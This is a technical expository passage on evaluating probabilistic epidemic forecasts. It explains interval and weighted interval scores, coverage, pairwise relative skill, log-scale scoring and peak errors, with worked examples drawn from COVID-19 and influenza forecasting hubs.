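Many forecasters publish only a median and several prediction intervals. The log score requires the probability of the exact outcome, which a few intervals don't provide. This missing information matters most for outcomes outside the widest interval. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster covering more than 50 US states and territories should expect about one outcome a week to fall outside the 98% intervals.

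The *interval score* needs only the lower limit $l$ and the upper limit $u$ of an interval with stated probability $1-\alpha$:

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u).$$

The first term is the spread of the forecast, and the others are penalties for overprediction and underprediction. Take an 80% interval from 100 to 200 cases, so that $\alpha = 0.2$ and each case outside the interval costs 10:

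| Outcome | Spread | Overprediction | Underprediction | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 230 | 100 | 0 | 300 | 400 |
| 90 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |

An outcome above the interval counts as underprediction because the forecast was too low. (The formula in *EpiFlow* (2026), on forecasting disease from wastewater, has these two labels the wrong way round.)

Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the interval they believe. Raising the upper limit of an 80% interval by one case always adds 1 to the spread, but it cuts the penalty by 10 whenever the outcome is above the limit. The change improves the expected score as long as the forecaster sees more than a 10% chance of a higher outcome. The best upper limit is therefore the forecaster's own 90% quantile, which is where the upper end of an 80% interval should be.

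The *weighted interval score* (WIS) combines $K$ intervals with the median $m$:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

Suppose the forecaster above also gives a median of 140 and a 50% interval from 120 to 165. If the outcome is 230, the median contributes 45, the 50% interval 76.25 and the 80% interval 40. Dividing their sum by 2.5 gives a WIS of 64.5, of which 8.5 is spread and 56 is underprediction. If the outcome is 150, the WIS is 10.5. The median's absolute errors are 90 and 10, so stating the uncertainty reduced the forecaster's penalty by 25.5 when the median was far off and increased it by only 0.5 when the median was nearly right.

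With many evenly spaced intervals, WIS approaches the CRPS. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams for the CDC, asked for a median and eleven intervals, from 10% to 98%. Bracher and colleagues used those eleven levels to compare WIS with the CRPS for 26 models from the 2016/17 influenza season, and found almost perfect agreement. The log score agreed less well. Two models with accurate central forecasts scored fairly well on WIS but terribly on the log score, because they gave too little probability to extreme outcomes.

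WIS doesn't remove the problems with cumulative counts. Errors in the totals build up beyond the first week of a forecast and can dominate an average across horizons, so Bracher and colleagues recommend looking at each horizon separately.

### Why coverage can't stand alone

The simplest check on a forecaster's confidence is *coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. If 95% intervals contain only half the outcomes, they are too narrow or in the wrong place.

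An interval from zero to the whole population always contains the outcome, but it is useless to a hospital. Even coverage of exactly 95% can be meaningless, because a forecaster could achieve it by giving that interval for 19 weeks out of 20 and one that cannot contain the outcome for the remaining week.

Coverage can also favour the worse of two serious models. Bracher and colleagues compared one-week forecasts by two statistical models, KCDE and SARIMA, for the 2016/17 influenza season. The 80% intervals contained 100% of the outcomes for KCDE and 88% for SARIMA, so SARIMA was closer to the 80% target. The intervals were about equally wide, but SARIMA received larger penalties for its misses, so its average WIS was worse, at 0.35 percentage points against 0.25 for KCDE.

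### Relative scores and missing weeks

A WIS of 500 might be excellent for the United States but terrible for a small town. Forecasters therefore often divide a model's average score by that of a baseline model, which usually predicts that the last observed count will continue. A ratio below 1 means the model did better than the baseline. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) uses this kind of ratio because raw WIS values aren't comparable between different quantities.

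The baseline also needs intervals. Forecasters commonly create them by collecting all past week-to-week changes, adding the same changes with their signs reversed, and drawing from the combined set at random to simulate the coming weeks. The median forecast then stays at about the last count, and the range widens for weeks further ahead.

Comparisons become harder when models miss some weeks. *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, on COVID-19 forecasts, notes that WIS tends to be lower when there are few cases, so a model that forecasts mainly in quiet periods gets a better average. Here are the average scores of two invented models over five quiet weeks and five busy ones:

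| | Quiet weeks | Busy weeks | All its forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 200 | 110 |
| Model B | 30 | No forecast | 30 |
| Baseline | 40 | 250 | 145 |

Model B has the lowest average only because it has no forecasts for the busy weeks. Dividing each model's average by the baseline's average for the same weeks isn't enough to correct this. The ratio is 0.76 for A and 0.75 for B, although A scored better than B in the weeks both models covered.

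*Pairwise comparison* scores each pair of models on the forecasts they share. The ratio of A's score to B's is 20/30, or 0.67, and the ratio of A's to the baseline's is 0.76. The geometric mean of these two ratios (the square root of their product) is A's relative skill, 0.71. The same calculation gives 1.06 for B and 1.33 for the baseline. Dividing each model's relative skill by the baseline's gives 0.54 for A and 0.80 for B, so A is now clearly ahead.

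*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) used this method for forecasts of US deaths. The method still needs enough overlap between the models' forecasts, and Bosse and colleagues advise including only models that made at least half of the forecasts. They also warn that standard significance tests can find differences too easily, because a model that does badly on one date may do badly in many places at once.

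### Do RMSE and WIS choose the same model?

*A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) compares two ways of forecasting an epidemic. A physics-informed neural network learns to match data while obeying a set of equations, here those of an epidemic. The researchers trained one network on simulated epidemics with a range of reproduction numbers and reporting delays, and reused it for every forecast. The mechanistic model simulates the same kind of epidemic with random infections and keeps the parameters whose simulations come closest to the data.

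Both models divided the population into 16 age groups and used the same stages of infection. Neither included any information about lockdowns or people's movements. Each week, the researchers fitted both models to the data so far and forecast the next four weeks.

They used two artificial epidemics, with $R_0$ of 1.5 and 2.0, and added random noise to the weekly infections. They also used weekly COVID-19 deaths in London from February to July 2020. The table gives RMSE and WIS relative to a baseline that repeats the last count, averaged over all four horizons:

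| Data | Model | RMSE | WIS | 50% coverage | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, $R_0 = 1.5$ | Neural network | 0.283 | 0.224 | 34% | 55% |
| | Mechanistic | 0.222 | 0.191 | 81% | 100% |
| Artificial, $R_0 = 2.0$ | Neural network | 0.162 | 0.126 | 21% | 32% |
| | Mechanistic | 0.119 | 0.094 | 96% | 100% |
| London deaths | Neural network | 2.926 | 2.629 | 8% | 39% |
| | Mechanistic | 4.954 | 3.879 | 18% | 44% |

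RMSE and WIS rank the models the same way on all three datasets. The mechanistic model does better than the neural network on both artificial epidemics. In London the neural network does better, but the baseline beats them both. The two scores also agree when the artificial data are noisier and when the London models use only the latest five weeks.

There are small exceptions at individual forecast horizons. Four weeks ahead in the slower artificial epidemic, the neural network has a slightly lower WIS than the mechanistic model (0.128 against 0.137), although the mechanistic model has lower point errors.

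WIS and RMSE agree partly because both depend on how far the forecasts are from the outcomes. When a forecast misses by much more than the width of its intervals, WIS is close to the absolute error. The researchers also calculated RMSE from the median forecasts, which WIS uses too, although the mean minimizes expected squared error. The result is good evidence that changing the score need not change which model ranks best, but it is less informative about models with similar medians and different intervals.

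Coverage shows whether a model's intervals are too narrow or too wide, which neither ranking does. On the artificial data, the network's intervals were much too narrow and the mechanistic model's were too wide. The network's intervals reflected only uncertainty about the parameters, while the mechanistic model also allowed for chance in who infects whom. In London, the mechanistic model had slightly better coverage despite its larger errors.

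The artificial epidemics were an easy test because they came from the same equations as the models. In London, both models kept predicting growth as deaths approached their peak. Their forecasts were about twice the actual figures one week ahead and four to seven times the actual figures at three and four weeks.

Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026) found more disagreement between RMSE and WIS in *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*. They tested 19 methods on daily US cases in twelve settings, which combined three waves, two ways of choosing the data for fitting and two forecast horizons. In six settings, the method with the lowest RMSE did not have the lowest WIS. In three of those six, however, the method with the lowest RMSE and the one with the lowest WIS were versions of the same ensemble, a forecast that combines several models.

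Two of their methods show what each score can miss:

| Method | Average RMSE | Average WIS | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 37,794 | 25,152 | 52.6% | 53,586 |
| Adaptive ensemble | 42,718 | 24,439 | 90.8% | 203,882 |

Exponential smoothing predicts that cases will stay at a weighted average of recent counts. It had the lowest RMSE of the ten methods in the study's summary, yet its 95% intervals missed nearly half the outcomes. The adaptive ensemble draws each day's forecast from one of ten models, favouring those that have recently matched the data. It had the lowest weighted interval score (WIS), and its intervals contained the outcome much more often.

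Anyone choosing by RMSE would pick the smoothing method and badly underestimate the uncertainty. WIS hardly penalised this overconfidence either, because the method's WIS was only 3% higher than the ensemble's. The ensemble's intervals were almost four times as wide, and the penalty for that width cancelled most of the benefit. A forecaster who needs reliable limits should check coverage as well as WIS.

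### Why keep a point error as well?

Some models produce only a single curve. The weighted interval score (WIS) of a single number is its absolute error, so *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* could show these models' average absolute errors beside the average WIS of the others. This treats a curve without intervals as if the modellers were certain of it, which is harsh but gives them a reason to state their uncertainty.

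A point error also helps to explain a change in WIS. If WIS improves and the absolute error doesn't, the improvement must have come from the intervals. Karami and colleagues found a similar pattern using RMSE as the point error. Their adaptive ensembles improved WIS and coverage more clearly than they improved the central forecast.

Absolute error fits better with WIS because it is in the same units and rewards forecasters for reporting the median, which they already do. RMSE is useful when a planner needs means, which can be added across regions, whereas medians generally can't. If 50 regions each have the lognormal forecast described earlier, their medians add up to 50,000 cases, but the expected total is about 82,000. Someone ordering treatments for all 50 regions needs the larger number, and squared error rewards forecasters for reporting the regional means that add up to it.

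### What WIS leaves out

WIS scores each date separately, so it doesn't measure whether a forecast describes a plausible epidemic. Suppose a forecaster knows that one of the next four weeks will have 1,000 cases and the others 200, but not which one. The forecast for every week is then a 25% chance of 1,000 and a 75% chance of 200. Another forecaster thinks each week independently has a 25% chance of 1,000 cases, and otherwise expects 200. Their weekly forecasts are identical and always get the same WIS, even though the first forecaster is certain that one week will have 1,000 cases and the second thinks there is a 32% chance that none will.

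A chart of the weekly medians would show 200 cases throughout, with no peak. Bracher and colleagues suggest also forecasting the highest weekly count within a period, which would distinguish these two beliefs. Forecasters can also use other scores to evaluate the shape of a forecast directly.

Using WIS also doesn't prevent researchers from testing a model on the data used to fit it. In the neural network study, the researchers ran their estimation procedure 100 times for each forecast and kept the run with the lowest WIS on the fitting data. That is a reasonable way to choose a run, but a low in-sample WIS is no better evidence of a good forecast than a low in-sample RMSE.

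When the weighted interval score (WIS) is calculated on the natural scale, large outbreaks dominate the average. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* notes that WIS is highly correlated with the size of the counts. Karami and colleagues gave their twelve settings equal weight, but the third wave accounts for 57% of the sum of the best WIS from each setting, and the first wave for less than 10%. A method could therefore do badly throughout the first wave and still have a good average.

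Bracher and colleagues defend this weighting by arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse mistake than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. A percentage error would treat the two alike. Their argument is good when the score is meant to reflect the harm done by a bad forecast, but less convincing when the question is which model describes the growth of an epidemic.

The weighted interval score (WIS) puts less weight on the latest counts than squared error does, but it still favors them. If a forecast's errors and intervals stay at the same percentage of the count, its WIS grows in proportion to the count. In the earlier example of 28 days of growth, the last week accounts for 94% of the total squared error and 76% of the total WIS. Scoring the logarithms of the counts would give every week the same weight.

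## Should errors be measured in cases or in growth rates?

Errors in cases matter most to a hospital that has to find a bed for every patient, but a health authority that needs to know whether a small outbreak is taking off is most concerned with errors in the growth rate. Forecasters normally calculate RMSE, mean absolute error and WIS from the counts themselves, on the *natural scale*, so these scores measure errors in cases. If forecasters first take logarithms of both the forecasts and the outcomes, the same scores measure errors in growth. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) recommend reporting scores on this *log scale* alongside the usual ones.

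### How logarithms measure growth

A forecaster starts from the latest count, $y_0$, and predicts the count $t$ days later. Growth may speed up or slow down in between, but the outcome always equals $y_0e^{\bar r t}$ for some average growth rate $\bar r$. The forecast equals $y_0e^{\hat r t}$, where $\hat r$ is the average rate that the forecaster expected. The absolute error of the logarithms is then

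$$\left|\ln(y_0e^{\hat r t}) - \ln(y_0e^{\bar r t})\right| = t\,|\hat r - \bar r|.$$

The log error of a forecast equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the forecast horizon, because the starting count cancels. If a forecaster expects growth of 0.15 per day and the true rate is 0.10, the log error after 14 days is 0.7, whether the outbreak began with 100 cases or 100,000.

On the natural scale the starting count doesn't cancel, and the direction of the mistake matters too. Overestimating the rate by $\epsilon$ gives an error of $y_0e^{\bar r t}(e^{\epsilon t}-1)$, and underestimating it by $\epsilon$ gives $y_0e^{\bar r t}(1-e^{-\epsilon t})$. Dividing the underestimate's error by the overestimate's gives

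$$\frac{1-e^{-\epsilon t}}{e^{\epsilon t}-1} = e^{-\epsilon t}.$$

For $\epsilon = 0.05$ per day and 14 days, this is $e^{-0.7}$, or about half. Here are the errors for an outbreak that starts with 1,000 cases a day and grows at 0.10 per day:

| Forecast growth rate | Forecast for day 14 | Actual count | Error in cases | Error in logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,014 | 4,055 | 2,041 | 0.7 |
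| 0.15 | 8,166 | 4,055 | 4,111 | 0.7 |

The squared error of the underestimate is only a quarter that of the overestimate. So if two models are equally wrong about growth, in opposite directions, RMSE favours the one that predicts slower growth.

Not every natural-scale score rewards guessing low. Absolute error rewards reporting the median, which is the same count on either scale. But with RMSE, the best forecast depends on the scale. In the earlier lognormal example, the forecaster should report the mean, 1,649, if RMSE is computed on counts, and the median, 1,000, if it is computed on logarithms.

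The equation for the log error assumes that the forecast starts from the correct count. If it doesn't, the log error also includes the error in that starting count, as it did for model A in the six-week example. The equation also uses only the average growth rate, so a forecast of no change gets a perfect score if cases double in one week and halve in the next.

Log errors are also close to percentage errors when a forecast is nearly right. For larger misses, log errors are fairer. A forecast of twice the outcome has a percentage error of 100% and a forecast of half the outcome only 50%, but both have a log error of 0.69. Bosse and colleagues find that log error is closest to the symmetric percentage error, which divides the error by the average of forecast and outcome and is 67% for both of these forecasts.

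### Why large outbreaks dominate the average

Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will have some error, because the outcome depends on chance. If the outcome follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, this forecaster's expected CRPS is $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $0.56\sigma$. WIS approximates the CRPS, so its expected value is similar.

If $\sigma$ is a fixed share of the mean, such as 20%, the expected score is about 11 cases when the mean is 100 and 1,128 when it is 10,000. An average of the two scores would depend almost entirely on the larger outbreak. Taking logarithms divides small deviations by the mean, so for both outbreaks the standard deviation becomes about 0.2 and the expected score about 0.11.

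Logarithms are right for this kind of variation only. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, their standard deviation is the square root of the mean, and scoring the square roots of the counts evens out the weights. The table shows how many times larger the ideal forecaster's expected score is for a mean of 10,000 than for a mean of 100:

| What the forecaster scores | Standard deviation proportional to the mean | Poisson counts |
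|---|---|---|
| Counts | 100 | 10 |
| Square roots of counts | 10 | 1 |
| Logarithms of counts | 1 | 0.1 |

If counts are Poisson, taking logarithms gives the smaller outbreak about ten times the weight of the larger one. This approximation works best when the forecast range is narrow.

Bosse and colleagues point out that the standard deviation will be proportional to the mean if forecasters can predict the growth rate equally well in small and large epidemics. That seems realistic for large counts, where uncertainty about transmission matters far more than chance in individual infections, but less so for a handful of cases, where chance matters much more.

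### The test on European forecasts

Bosse and colleagues checked this using data from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from many teams. They used seven models that had forecast cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead in 32 locations, over 92 weeks from March 2021 to December 2022. They added 1 to every count before taking logarithms, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

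They first measured how the WIS of the hub's ensemble depended on the size of its median forecast, by fitting

$$\text{WIS} = e^{\alpha} \times \text{median}^{\,\beta}.$$

A slope $\beta$ of 1 would support logarithms, and a slope of 0.5 would support square roots. All eight slopes were closer to 1:

| Weeks ahead | Slope for cases | Slope for deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.876 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 0.877 | 0.867 |
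| 3 | 0.855 | 0.885 |
| 4 | 0.837 | 0.891 |

Take two forecasts of cases two weeks ahead, one with a median of 10 and the other with a median of 100,000. By the fitted line, the WIS of the larger forecast is about 3,200 times that of the smaller one. With square roots, the fitted ratio is still about 35. With logarithms the smaller forecast has the higher score, by a factor of about 2. Logarithms therefore overcorrect slightly, as a slope just below 1 implies, but they do much better than square roots. (The thresholds of 1 and 0.5 strictly apply to an ideal forecaster, which the ensemble wasn't, so the slopes also reflect its mistakes.)

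The choice of scale mattered little for ranking models on a single forecast. When the forecasts are single numbers, this is because if two are both too high or both too low, the one closer in cases is also closer in logarithms. The order can change only when the outcome lies between them. For an outcome of 1,000, a forecast of 500 is closer than one of 1,800 in cases but farther away in logarithms.

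Averages over many dates and places gave noticeably different rankings, and the two scales agreed less at longer horizons. Among the case forecasts, two models moved the most:

- ILM-EKF improved on the log scale. It often predicted too many cases, and logarithms reduced the penalty for overshooting.
- The hub's baseline got worse. Its intervals often included zero, which makes them very wide in logarithms.

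The ensemble ranked first on both scales, which is reassuring for anyone who used it but doesn't help someone choosing between the individual models.

The data were cleaner than they would be in a live evaluation. Bosse and colleagues removed about 13% of the observations as anomalies. They also removed a few wildly wrong forecasts, fewer than 0.2% of any model's total, which would have had a large effect on the averages. They say a normal evaluation should usually keep such forecasts.

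American influenza forecasts show a more dramatic change. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, scored forecasts of weekly hospital admissions on both scales. These are some of their results for 2022–23, relative to a baseline with a score of 1:

| Model | Relative WIS, counts | Relative WIS, logs |
|---|---|---|
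| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| FluSight ensemble | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| CEPH-Rtrend_fluH | 0.84 | 1.07 |
| JHU_IDD-CovidSP | 1.88 | 0.82 |

JHU_IDD-CovidSP ranked last of 18 models on counts but sixth on logarithms. Its 95% intervals contained 80% of the outcomes, almost the same as the ensemble's 81%, so it probably made some very large errors when admissions were high and did quite well otherwise. CEPH-Rtrend_fluH was better than the baseline on counts but worse on logarithms.

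In each season, the same five models ranked highest on both scales. Mathis and colleagues write that every team kept its rank in 2021–22, but in their table this is true only near the top. Two lower-ranked models, GT-FluFNP and CU-ensemble, did worse than the baseline when scored on counts and slightly better than it when scored on logarithms. The scale therefore seems to matter less for finding the best few models than for judging the rest.

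### Missed peaks and missed upswings

One point in favour of RMSE is that natural-scale error, which is measured in cases, heavily penalises a model that predicts further growth when an epidemic has already peaked, because counts are then at their highest. In the German forecasts examined by Bosse and colleagues, overshooting a peak in spring 2022 contributed a lot to the ensemble's total score on the natural scale and much less on the log scale. Failing to predict the upswing of July 2021, when numbers were low, added little to the score on the natural scale and more on the log scale.

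The invented ten-week outbreak shows the effect on RMSE. The exponential curve fitted to its first three weeks keeps doubling through the peak in week 5, while a forecaster who repeats the last count predicts 40 cases in each of weeks 4 to 6.

| Forecast for weeks 4 to 6 | RMSE, cases | RMSE, logs |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 144 | 0.87 |
| No change | 41 | 0.70 |

The exponential forecast's error is 3.5 times the flat forecast's when measured in counts, but only 1.25 times when measured in logarithms. Counts are therefore the better scale for this comparison if the main concern is a model that keeps growing past the peak. They have this advantage only when the scored data include the peak, because the growth phase alone contains no overshoot for RMSE to penalise.

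Two more invented models show how the choice can reverse a ranking. Model C is slow to notice a new wave but does well near the peak, while model D notices the wave and then overshoots:

| Moment | Actual cases | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the wave | 200 | 100 | 180 |
| Just after the peak | 8,000 | 9,000 | 14,000 |
| Average absolute error, cases | | 550 | 3,010 |
| Average absolute error, logs | | 0.41 | 0.33 |

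Model C is far better when errors are measured in counts, entirely because of the peak. Model D is somewhat better on a log scale, because C forecast only half the true count at the start.

A hospital manager deciding when to cancel planned operations would do better with C, because D's forecast at the peak includes thousands of patients who never arrive. An authority deciding when to reopen testing sites would prefer D. The right scale therefore depends on which turning point matters more for the decision.

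### Should large outbreaks count for more?

Scores that measure errors in cases give most weight to the places and weeks with the most cases. Bracher and colleagues defend this weighting on the grounds that large errors do more harm.

The argument is weaker when an outbreak is still small. If cases double every week, a response that starts a week late faces roughly twice as many cases. An error of 100 cases at the start of a wave may therefore do more harm than its size suggests, because it can delay measures that would have prevented thousands of later cases. Bosse and colleagues also note that decision-makers may care especially about numbers that start to rise from a low level.

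Hospital capacity also depends on the size of the population. Fifty unexpected patients might fill the only hospital in a small region but hardly affect a large city. Dividing counts by population makes large and small regions more comparable, and *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) does this with a per-capita WIS. Within each region, however, errors at the peak still outweigh those in quiet weeks.

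Bosse and colleagues suggest that users could also combine scores from several scales in a weighted sum. The weights would make explicit how much a planner cares about peaks compared with upswings. Somebody would still have to choose them, and there is no natural way to weigh a log error of 0.1 against an error of 100 cases.

### Zeros and very small counts

The logarithm of zero is undefined, and weekly counts of zero are common in small places. The usual solution is to score $\ln(x + a)$, where $a$ is a small constant. Bosse and colleagues used $a = 1$. Their rule of thumb is that the constant makes little difference to counts more than five times its size and almost none to counts more than fifty times its size.

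For smaller counts it matters a great deal. Here are the log errors of a forecast that misses by three cases and one that misses by 3,000:

| Constant $a$ | Forecast 0, outcome 3 | Forecast 1,000, outcome 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8.01 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 1.38 |

If 1 is added to every count before taking logs, forecasting 0 cases when 3 occur is about as bad as forecasting 1,000 when 4,000 occur. If 0.001 is added instead, the error on the three cases becomes almost six times as large, although three cases could easily be chance. In the European data, a constant of 0.001 gave the smallest locations the largest weight. When Bosse and colleagues set the constant to ten times the median count, the weights looked much like those on the natural scale. The constant therefore determines where a score lies between weighting locations equally and weighting them by size.

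Intervals that reach zero cause a related problem because they are very wide on the log scale. After adding 1, a range of 0 to 50 cases has a width of 3.9 in logarithms, while a range of 10,000 to 12,000 has a width of 0.18. This is why the European hub's baseline did worse on the log scale. Its 50% intervals for German cases sometimes included zero, as in July 2021. Bosse and colleagues say one could call such intervals unreasonable and the penalty fair, but they also suggest adding 10 instead of 1 as a possible solution.

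They advise plotting the effect of several constants and choosing one that gives places and periods the desired weight. Evaluators should choose the constant before they see the models' scores, so that they can't pick one to favour a particular model.

### Why the logarithm has to come first

Taking the logarithm of each WIS or CRPS after calculating it would also stop large outbreaks from dominating, but the result is no longer a proper score. Bosse and colleagues demonstrated this with outcomes whose logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Forecasters got the best expected CRPS by stating a standard deviation of 1, whether CRPS was calculated on counts or on their logarithms. When Bosse and colleagues took the logarithm of the CRPS itself, the best standard deviation to state was 0.9, which is overconfident.

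Taking logarithms of the scores rewards very low ones heavily. A cautious forecaster who always scores 20 has a better average than a reckless one who scores 1 half the time and 100 the other half (20 against 50.5, where lower is better). But the reckless forecaster has the better average logarithm, 2.3 against 3.0. Narrow intervals produce this mixture of very good and very bad scores.

Taking logarithms of the counts before calculating errors only changes the quantity that forecasters are predicting. Any transformation that keeps larger counts larger, such as a logarithm or a square root, is safe if evaluators define it without using the forecasts or the outcomes. Dividing by the last count known before the forecast is also safe, but dividing by the eventual outcome, as percentage errors do, generally isn't.

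CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* may have this problem. It takes logarithms of the counts, calculates WIS, and then compares the geometric mean of each model's WIS with the baseline's. The description doesn't make clear whether the CDC took geometric means of individual scores or of ratios of average scores. A geometric mean is the exponential of an average logarithm, so applying it to individual scores rewards overconfidence in the same way as taking the logarithm of a CRPS after calculating it. The problem is much smaller if the CDC applied it to ratios of average scores, as Cramer and colleagues did in their pairwise comparisons.

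### Which scale do forecasting hubs use?

Practice in 2025 and 2026 is mixed, even within the CDC. Its evaluation for 2023–24 used logarithms so that states with many admissions wouldn't dominate. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) did the same for forecasts of hospital admissions from 2021/22 to 2024/25.

In another paper that year, *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers compared ways of combining the FluSight models and reported WIS on the natural scale, in admissions. They sensibly kept national forecasts separate from those for states and territories. In 2024–25 the standard ensemble had an average WIS of 2,828 for the whole country and 75 for states and territories. If they had pooled one national forecast with 52 smaller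 ones, it would have contributed about 42% of the total. Delphi's *season summary 2025*, from a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, also quotes natural-scale WIS from the influenza hub's dashboard.

Published rankings are hard to compare because evaluations measure errors on different scales. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that its model ranked first of 36 on average weighted interval score (WIS) in 2024–25 but 11th on relative WIS. If the relative scores used logarithms, as in the CDC's evaluations, the change of scale could explain the gap, but so could differences in which forecasts each team submitted.

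European evaluations seem to rely more on the natural scale, even though Bosse and colleagues used European data to make their case. *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, published in November 2026, scored COVID-19 forecasts from the European hub with ordinary WIS and didn't mention logarithms. It analysed each country separately and divided by the score of a reference ensemble, which removes most of the effect of country size, but weeks with many cases still count for more within each country. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) now runs a successor to the hub, RespiCast, which also covers influenza-like illness and other acute respiratory infections. Its public description doesn't specify a scoring scale.

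*Networked SIRS model with Kalman filter state estimation for epidemic monitoring* sums errors in the square root of incidence across 28 European countries, to balance large countries with small ones and periods of high incidence with periods of low incidence. Judging by the slopes from the European hub, large countries probably still get more weight.

Forecasting hubs can now easily publish scores on both scales. *Package 'hubPredEvalsData'*, part of hubverse's shared tools for hubs, can show WIS on the log scale beside WIS on the original scale. It lists coverage only once, because taking logarithms of both the outcome and the interval's endpoints doesn't change whether the outcome falls inside the interval.

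## How can a score show whether a forecast caught the turn?

A forecaster can have a good average score and still fail in the few weeks when an epidemic turns. Some scores measure performance in those weeks directly, for example by the error in the predicted date of the peak. But judging forecasts only by the turns that happened favours a forecaster who always predicts a turn.

### What the averages hid

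In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead by 24 teams. They divided each state's record into phases using estimates of $R_t$, the average number of people each case infects at a given time. They classed a week as increasing if $R_t$ was above 1 with 90% probability, and as decreasing if it was below 1 with 90% probability. Weeks between an increase and a decrease were a peak, and weeks between a decrease and an increase were a nadir, or low point.

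Most teams did worst when cases were rising, and next worst when they were falling. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the reported values. The last forecasts that the CDC published, in December 2021, had the worst WIS of the whole period, and in most places the reported cases fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

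Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline for states and territories, although the abstract says that most forecasts did. Even when cases were rising or falling, the baseline's flat line beat most teams. Lopez and colleagues explain that it won only because its intervals were wider.

Two ensembles beat the baseline in every phase, but one of them, LNQ-ens1, stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves. When comparing phases, Lopez and colleagues adjusted for the number of cases, but they measured every phase against the baseline's average over all phases. The poor result for growth phases is therefore partly because growth is harder to forecast than a lull.

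Influenza forecasts show the same contrast. In 2022–23 the FluSight ensemble did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory. But Mathis and colleagues report that in its worst week, its 95% intervals contained 29% of the observed values for forecasts one week ahead and 15% for forecasts four weeks ahead.

### Why the US hub stopped publishing longer forecasts

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub had already cut most of its case forecasts by the time the CDC stopped publishing them. On 6 September 2021 the Hub dropped case forecasts three and four weeks ahead from its official ensemble, and by 27 September it published only those one week ahead. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues, who included the Hub's leaders, explained the decision.

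The ensemble beat the baseline at every horizon, so its average accuracy was no reason to stop, but its coverage was more worrying. One week ahead, the 95% intervals contained between 89% and 92% of outcomes for cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Coverage for deaths was still 88% at four weeks, but coverage for cases was below 80% at both three and four weeks. The misses also came in long runs, often while cases were changing quickly.

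Reich and colleagues had set no criteria in advance. After looking at the charts, they settled on an informal rule that a forecast was reliable enough to publish if the coverage of its 95% intervals never stayed below 50% for more than three weeks in a row. Nearly all the forecasts they suspended had failed this test.

One bad week would have proved little, because states tend to rise and fall together and one surprise can spoil the forecasts for most of them. If the intervals were right on average, they would miss 5% of outcomes. They could then miss in more than half the states in at most 10% of weeks, because any more would push the overall miss rate above 5%. Four such weeks in a row would be a bad sign if the weeks were independent.

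Longer forecasts don't give separate tests, though. Suppose transmission jumps unexpectedly in week 10 and stays high. A forecaster working one week ahead misses week 10 and can then adjust. One working four weeks ahead has already made the forecasts for weeks 10 to 13, and all four may miss. One surprise is enough to break the rule at that horizon. The stronger evidence is that the failures returned in several separate waves.

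### A late peak against a flat line

To test whether RMSE can be used to identify a forecast with the right shape, suppose an outbreak had 500 cases last week. Over the next four weeks, weekly cases peak at 1,000 and then fall quickly. One forecaster predicts this curve a week late, another predicts that cases will stay at 500 a week, and a third predicts growth of 50% a week.

| Week | Actual cases | Late peak | Flat line | Steady growth |
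|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 500 | 500 | 750 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 800 | 500 | 1,125 |
| 3 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,688 |
| 4 | 250 | 500 | 500 | 2,531 |
| RMSE | | 333 | 317 | 1,288 |

The flat line has the lowest RMSE, although only the late forecast contains a peak. RMSE penalizes the late forecast twice for one mistake, once for missing the cases in weeks 1 and 2 and again for predicting them in weeks 3 and 4. The flat line still scores best, though narrowly, with mean absolute error or with RMSE on a log scale. RMSE does give the forecast of steady growth a poor score, because the scored weeks include the decline.

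Which forecast is better depends on its use. A hospital that needs to know how many patients it will have in week 3 would be better off with the flat line. A manager who wants to know whether a surge is coming, and roughly how large it will be, would learn much more from the late forecast.

### Errors in the peak week and peak size

The most direct remedy is to measure the peak itself:

$$\text{timing error} = \hat t_{\text{peak}} - t_{\text{peak}}, \qquad \text{size error} = \hat y_{\text{peak}} - y_{\text{peak}},$$

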